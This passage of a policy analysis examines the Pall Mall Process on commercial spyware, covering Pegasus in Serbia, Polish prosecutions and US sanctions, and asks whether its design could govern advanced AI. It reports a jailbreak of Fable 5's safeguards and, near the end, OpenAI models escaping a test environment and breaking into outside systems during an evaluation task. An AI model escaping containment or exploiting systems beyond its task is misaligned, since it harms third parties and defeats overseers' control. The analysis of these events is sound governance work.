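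### Pegasus in Serbia

Without systematic reporting, individual cases attract much of the attention. One of the most prominent of 2026 concerns Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026), which draws on work with the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, found with high confidence that someone had hacked him with Pegasus that year. Apple warned Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, that he was a target of mercenary spyware.

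Earlier in 2026, SHARE and its partners had found that attackers used advanced spyware against at least 14 people in Serbia, including protesters, activists and members of opposition parties. The attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections on 29 March. The Citizen Lab describes the targeting as part of broader state repression.

These findings show that Pegasus remained in use against political opponents two years after the Lancaster House conference. They do not show that any government broke a commitment under the Process, because neither Serbia nor Israel, where NSO Group was founded, supports the Code. The findings also cannot show whether the Process has reduced abuse elsewhere. That would require a count of attacks over time, and investigators find only the cases they have the access and resources to examine. A rise in detected infections could reflect better detection rather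 than more attacks.

The Serbian case shows a limit to what the coalition can achieve through its own purchasing, since a vendor that its members refuse to buy from can still earn money from customers outside the group. The case also tests the new advice to firms. Repeated forensic findings that the opposition was targeted before an election are about as credible a sign of serious misuse as a vendor is likely to receive, so a company that followed the Guidelines would stop supporting the customer responsible.

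### Prosecutions in Poland

Poland, by contrast, has supported the Code since April 2025. On 1 December 2026 its prosecutors announced they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government, led by the Law and Justice party. The next day Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that the party had used the spyware to listen to the opposition, including him. His justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said the former national prosecutor Bogdan Święczkowski had requested surveillance of the lawyer Roman Giertych and received weekly reports on his conversations, including some covered by legal privilege. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports both statements.

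The Code's accountability pillar calls for criminal proceedings against officials, and few countries have gone as far as Poland. But its investigation is weak evidence for the Code's influence. The alleged abuses took place under a government that left office in December 2023, before the Process began, and the change of government is enough to explain the inquiry. The accusers are political rivals of the accused, and some of them say they were targets. Courts have yet to test the charges. A government investigating its own current officials would be better evidence of the Code's effect.

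Tusk also said that the owner of Pegasus "had full access" to the information Polish agencies collected, a claim that bears directly on the Industry Guidelines. NSO Group did not respond to requests for comment, but it has long denied such access, and in 2024 a spokesperson said only clients operate the system. Amnesty International's analysis of the company's internal documents supports a more limited version of the allegation. Amnesty found that NSO Group runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and relays its data, and that it monitors customers' systems. Amnesty had also found evidence that Intellexa could still remotely access the systems of its Predator customers.

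The Guidelines ask vendors to monitor their customers for abuse, which requires some knowledge of how customers use the product. But a vendor that can see their activity will find it harder to deny responsibility for what they do, and may hold sensitive data about the victims. Elina Castillo Jiménez of Amnesty told Starks that governments now have to trust the industry's assurances with "no transparency nor independent audit". An independent auditor could check for misuse without giving the vendor open access to agencies' intelligence, but the agencies would have to give the auditor access.

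### American sanctions, the trade blacklist and visa bans

The United States has used stronger measures than either Pall Mall text contains. Treasury sanctions bar Americans from doing business with the people and companies named. In 2024 the Biden administration sanctioned seven individuals and several companies linked to Intellexa. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) describes these as the first American sanctions over alleged misuse of spyware.

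On 30 December 2025, about eight months after the United States announced its support for the Code, the Treasury removed three of the seven people from the list: Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* describes Hamou as a specialist in offshore companies. Gambazzi's company allegedly held the distribution rights to Predator, and Harpaz was allegedly a top executive. The Treasury told Reuters reporter Raphael Satter that it had acted on a petition for reconsideration, and that all three had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa.

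If they had left the business, lifting the sanctions was reasonable, since the prospect of removal gives others a reason to leave. Outsiders need to see the evidence to judge whether they had left. A group of senators had already asked the Treasury and the State Department for a briefing, and in a letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) they called the request "even more critical" after the decision. The senators pointed out that foreign users of Predator had tried to spy on members of Congress.

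The Commerce Department's Entity List instead restricts what American suppliers can provide to a listed company. The department added NSO Group in 2021 for supplying spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. The company was still on the list in May 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), although it said in late 2025 that American investors had acquired it. It had also hired David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and an ally of President Trump. Tech Policy Press reports that Friedman promised to recruit American law enforcement agencies as customers, and that NSO Group spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. The company's spending to get off the list suggests that being listed hurt its business.

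Visa bans are the hardest of the three measures to assess because American law keeps visa records confidential, and outsiders cannot track additions and removals as they can with the other two lists. The bans can deter executives who want to travel to the United States or whose families live there, but they leave the company free to trade.

None of these measures came out of the Pall Mall Process, and their recent history shows how much they depend on the administration in office. Michael De Dora of Access Now told Michigan Public that this had been a "really troubling period" for American action on spyware. Yet the measures can reach companies whose home governments have stayed out of the Process. In September 2026 members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to blacklist Appin, an Indian hacking-for-hire firm that, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Techdirt, stole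 secrets from executives, politicians and military officials around the world. India has stayed out of the Process, but the United States can blacklist Appin without its consent.

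## Using the Pall Mall Process as a model for AI

Governments could use the Pall Mall Process for AI in two ways. They could extend it, treating AI-enabled hacking tools as CCICs and applying the existing Code and Industry Guidelines to the firms that sell them. Or they could copy its design to address dangerous AI capabilities in general, including ones unrelated to hacking, such as help with making biological weapons. Diplomats are already discussing what AI means for the Process. Proposals to copy it are hard to find, and most analysts who look to cyber policy for lessons about AI draw on policies other than the Process.

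### Cyber policy as a blueprint

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) comes closest to using the Pall Mall Process as a model for AI. It was written for the Paris Peace Forum ahead of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Forum brings governments, companies and campaigners together on global problems. The paper never mentions the Process, although Pablo Rice had commented on the Pall Mall consultation for RUSI. It draws instead on UN cyber norms, cybercrime treaties and groups with a narrow task, such as the 68-member International Counter Ransomware Initiative.

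The experts Rice and Lindsey Curtet consulted expected AI to make cyberattacks faster, more frequent and available to more people, but not to change their basic nature in the short term. Rice and Lindsey Curtet therefore want governments to adapt existing rules before writing new ones. They propose that officials check whether an AI-driven risk falls within the scope of an existing framework, assess how well current measures cover it, identify the gaps, compare the cost of adapting the framework with the cost of creating a new one, and then choose. Governments would negotiate new rules only for severe risks that existing ones cannot handle. Applied to the Pall Mall Process, this method favours extending it, because a working framework for intrusion tools already exists. Governments might later use the same method for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

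Two months later, the Code's supporters themselves addressed AI in paragraph 2.b of the preface. They acknowledged that it can help defenders, but expected it to make intrusion tools more available and "more difficult to monitor and regulate". But none of the Code's 47 practices mentions AI.

The forecast has held up. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a new layer of brokers, some of whom resell access to mainstream models through pools of fraudulent accounts, while others sell subscriptions to models they have stripped of safeguards or trained for attacks. In a September report, the American developer Anthropic (2026) listed commercial spyware vendors among those misusing its Claude models, alongside criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups.

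Extending the Process to these vendors requires no new rationale, because a firm that uses AI to write exploits is still selling exploits. The criminal brokers are harder to reach. The Code's supporters intend to cooperate against the supply of intrusion tools to criminals, but a seller who already breaks the law has little reason to follow a standard of responsible conduct.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

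Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to make it generally available. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a marked improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

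Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic added another 150 organisations in 15 countries in June.

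Mythos does not fit easily into the existing Process. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, the model's hacking ability appeared along with many other improvements, without specialised training. Rules limited to products sold as hacking tools would not cover such a model, but extending them to all products capable of hacking would soon mean regulating most advanced AI.

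The analysts who responded to Mythos proposed different remedies. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants independent evaluation before release, supported by a "safety case". This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, an idea borrowed from aviation and energy. Chatham House draws on the cyber crises of 2017 and urges middle powers to build joint response teams and diplomatic backchannels. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to monitor AI agents after deployment and control who obtains high-risk access to models and computing. The Paris Peace Forum mainly wants better evidence, including an annual index of AI misuse in cyberspace. None of these proposals is a Pall Mall-style code for AI, but all of them could inform one.

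Starks reported that AI's possible impact on the Process was a key topic at the Pall Mall conference in November 2026. The French Foreign Ministry told Martin that AI, automation and new business models raise new questions for governments and companies. Both accounts concern extending the Process to address AI, and neither mentions a plan to apply its design to other AI risks.

Extending the Code to AI could soon matter for its supporters' own conduct. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum, issued in summer 2026, that creates a programme for American companies to conduct cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. Companies in the programme would provide intrusion services to a government that supports the Code, so the Code's provisions on authorisation and oversight ought to apply.

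### The case for copying the design

Like commercial cyber intrusion tools, advanced AI has both legitimate and harmful uses, the mix that led the Process not to pursue a ban. Defenders can use Mythos to find and repair the same flaws that attackers could use it to find and exploit. Private companies also control the supply. Americans for Responsible Innovation praises Anthropic's restraint but notes that little in current rules would require the next developer to act the same way.

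Governments have the same conflicting roles in AI as in the spyware market. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified systems. Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency to use Mythos in offensive operations. That month the White House restricted foreigners' access to the model. The Code has most to offer here, because it covers governments as regulators, customers and users. Rice and Lindsey Curtet observe that AI governance concentrates on developers, and that regulation of users is "notably absent from the debate".

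A small coalition also looks attractive when universal agreement is far off. Pall Mall's founders began without waiting for it. A UN advisory body examined seven non-UN AI initiatives and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

Even so, the Pall Mall Process moved slowly compared with AI development. The Code came 14 months after the London declaration, and the Industry Guidelines took another 19. British officials estimate that AI hacking capabilities double every four months, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. At that rate, these capabilities would grow about elevenfold in the time it took to produce the Code. An AI code would therefore have to set procedures for assessing new models, because any list of dangerous capabilities would be out of date by the time it was signed.

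### Three provisions applied to AI models

The Code's provisions on know-your-customer checks, end-user licensing and exclusion from government purchasing are a practical test of the analogy. The following comparison is the author's own analysis. It applies these provisions first to a hosted model, which the developer runs on its own servers for vetted users, and then to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without permission.

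**Know your customer.** This rule suits hosted models because the developer can check an organisation before opening an account, as Anthropic did for Glasswing, and can then see what the customer asks the model to do. NSO Group, by contrast, says that only its clients operate Pegasus. Checks get weaker as a service grows from a few hundred organisations to the general public, which is how brokers obtain pools of fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can also gain access through contractors. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor.

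A know-your-customer duty may not work for developers of open-weight models, because they may have no customers to check. The Paris Peace Forum notes that once developers release a model's weights, they can see almost nothing of how people use it. It also reports that malicious activity is moving towards such models, so defenders can see less of it. Governments could shift the duty to companies that rent out computing power, one of the choke points Csernatoni and Pawlak identify, but that would miss anyone with enough hardware of their own.

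**End-user licensing.** The Code's supporters would approve exports only to a specific end user for a defined lawful purpose. Such a licence is easier to enforce for a hosted AI model than for spyware, because the developer can close the account. Restricting the purpose is harder, because a bank could obtain a model to repair its own software and then use it on someone else's, and only continuous monitoring would reveal the change.

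The United States tried a much blunter control in June 2026. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts how Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak that bypassed those safeguards. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The order was still in force when Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July. Anthropic introduced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

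That failure is stronger evidence against nationality rules than against licences for named users. Glasswing already had a list of approved organisations, which a government could have licensed. But developers need systems for sorting users before an order arrives, or they will have to cut off everyone to comply with a restriction on some users.

A licensing officer can make only one decision about an open-weight model, before it is published. Approval would cover every user and every purpose, which is the opposite of what the provision requires. Refusal would amount to a ban on publication, which is much harsher than anything in the Code. The Code's supporters said that controls should not hinder legitimate cybersecurity work.

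The Code's supporters want to exclude irresponsible vendors from government contracts. This threat is weaker against leading AI developers than against spyware vendors, because governments are the spyware industry's main customers, while AI developers also sell to businesses and the public. Governments can also exclude a vendor for insisting on safeguards. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, with a $200 million contract at stake. Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal targeting without human oversight, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI won a military contract within hours.

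Excluding firms from government contracts would have some effect on open-weight developers. A ministry could refuse to buy hosting or support from a firm that had published a dangerous model, which might make the firm hesitate before publishing another. But copies already in circulation would remain, and a developer that gives its models away may not need the ministry's business.

Overall, the provisions transfer fairly well to hosted models. In one respect they would work better than they do for spyware, because the developer of a hosted model keeps control of it after the sale. For open-weight models, almost all the opportunity to influence how they are used comes before release.

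### Where AI models differ from spyware

An abusive police force that is refused Pegasus loses little beyond the spyware itself, whereas a customer refused a general-purpose AI model also loses its help with research, programming and everything else it does well. Fable 5 was an attempt to avoid that loss by blocking only the risky functions, but the jailbreak showed how fragile the separation between risky and useful functions can be.

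Copying is a deeper problem because, unlike spyware, a stolen or published AI model needs no support from its developer and can look for new flaws once software companies have fixed the old ones. Capabilities can also spread without theft, through ordinary research or through distillation, in which competitors train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that no single developer can control this spread. This supports collective rules, but a coalition that leaves out important developers would face almost the same problem.

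The available estimates suggest that restrictions delay wider access to comparable capabilities by months. The Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who puts open models six to nine months behind the leading closed ones, and IAPS estimates that Chinese models lag by about seven months. If Lambert is right, open models should match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027.

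The Stimson Center therefore objects to making access controls the centre of policy, arguing that they concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. While the US government was tightening access to Mythos, the Trump administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the country's main civilian cybersecurity agency. The Stimson Center's objection is a serious one to relying on a Pall Mall design alone, but it is weaker against temporary limits, which the Center accepts may have been right for Mythos. A seven-month delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing software, which is what Glasswing was set up for. But fixing flaws is harder than finding them, and organisations already struggle to install the fixes they have.

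The best counterargument is that there are few frontier AI developers. Many spyware firms are obscure, whereas regulators know who builds the most capable AI models and where. Chatham House thinks the next advance on the scale of Mythos is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. A coalition that included the United States could influence much of frontier AI development by working with a few companies.

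China's absence would hurt such a coalition more than Israel's has hurt the Pall Mall Process. Chinese companies publish capable open models that developers around the world have adopted, and British or French purchasing rules would not stop them. In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments said they would reopen their dialogue on AI safety. For open-weight models, those talks may matter more than any agreement among like-minded states.

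Other countries would have their own reasons for suspicion. Some developing states already resent British and French efforts to limit their access to intrusion tools, and most governments had no access to Mythos either. An AI coalition could at least offer members that met its standards early access to powerful models for defence, a practical benefit that the Pall Mall Process has never been able to give its supporters.

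The Code is least useful when no sale is involved. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, including a prototype intended only for internal use, escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Just Security, the models exploited numerous zero-days while pursuing a narrow evaluation task. There was no customer to vet or export to license. Even compulsory testing before release would not necessarily have helped, because the harm happened during a test.

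The nearest provision in the Code is 10.a.iv, under which governments would encourage developers and users of CCICs to maintain a "robust ICT security perimeter" against leaks. This is a minor item for spyware, but a code for AI would have to make it one of the main commitments, covering containment of models under test, protection against theft and prompt reporting when something goes wrong.

### Companies as signatories

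Some of this appears in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

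Two days later, the Pall Mall governments adopted guidelines that no spyware vendor had to sign. The Paris Call is better in this respect, because customers and journalists can hold the companies that signed it to their word, and a developer is usually the first to know when its model has misbehaved. Its weakness is that the United States, the government with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign it, though it has endorsed both Pall Mall texts. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either.

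Google did accept the Dumfries House Principles, ten general commitments on "responsible development" that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft also support (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December). Developers seem willing to sign principles. A stronger arrangement would combine those principles with the purchasing power that the Pall Mall Process relies on, so that a company that failed to vet its users or report an incident would risk losing public contracts. France has backed both the Industry Guidelines and the Paris Call, and could write such a condition into its own contracts without waiting for another conference.
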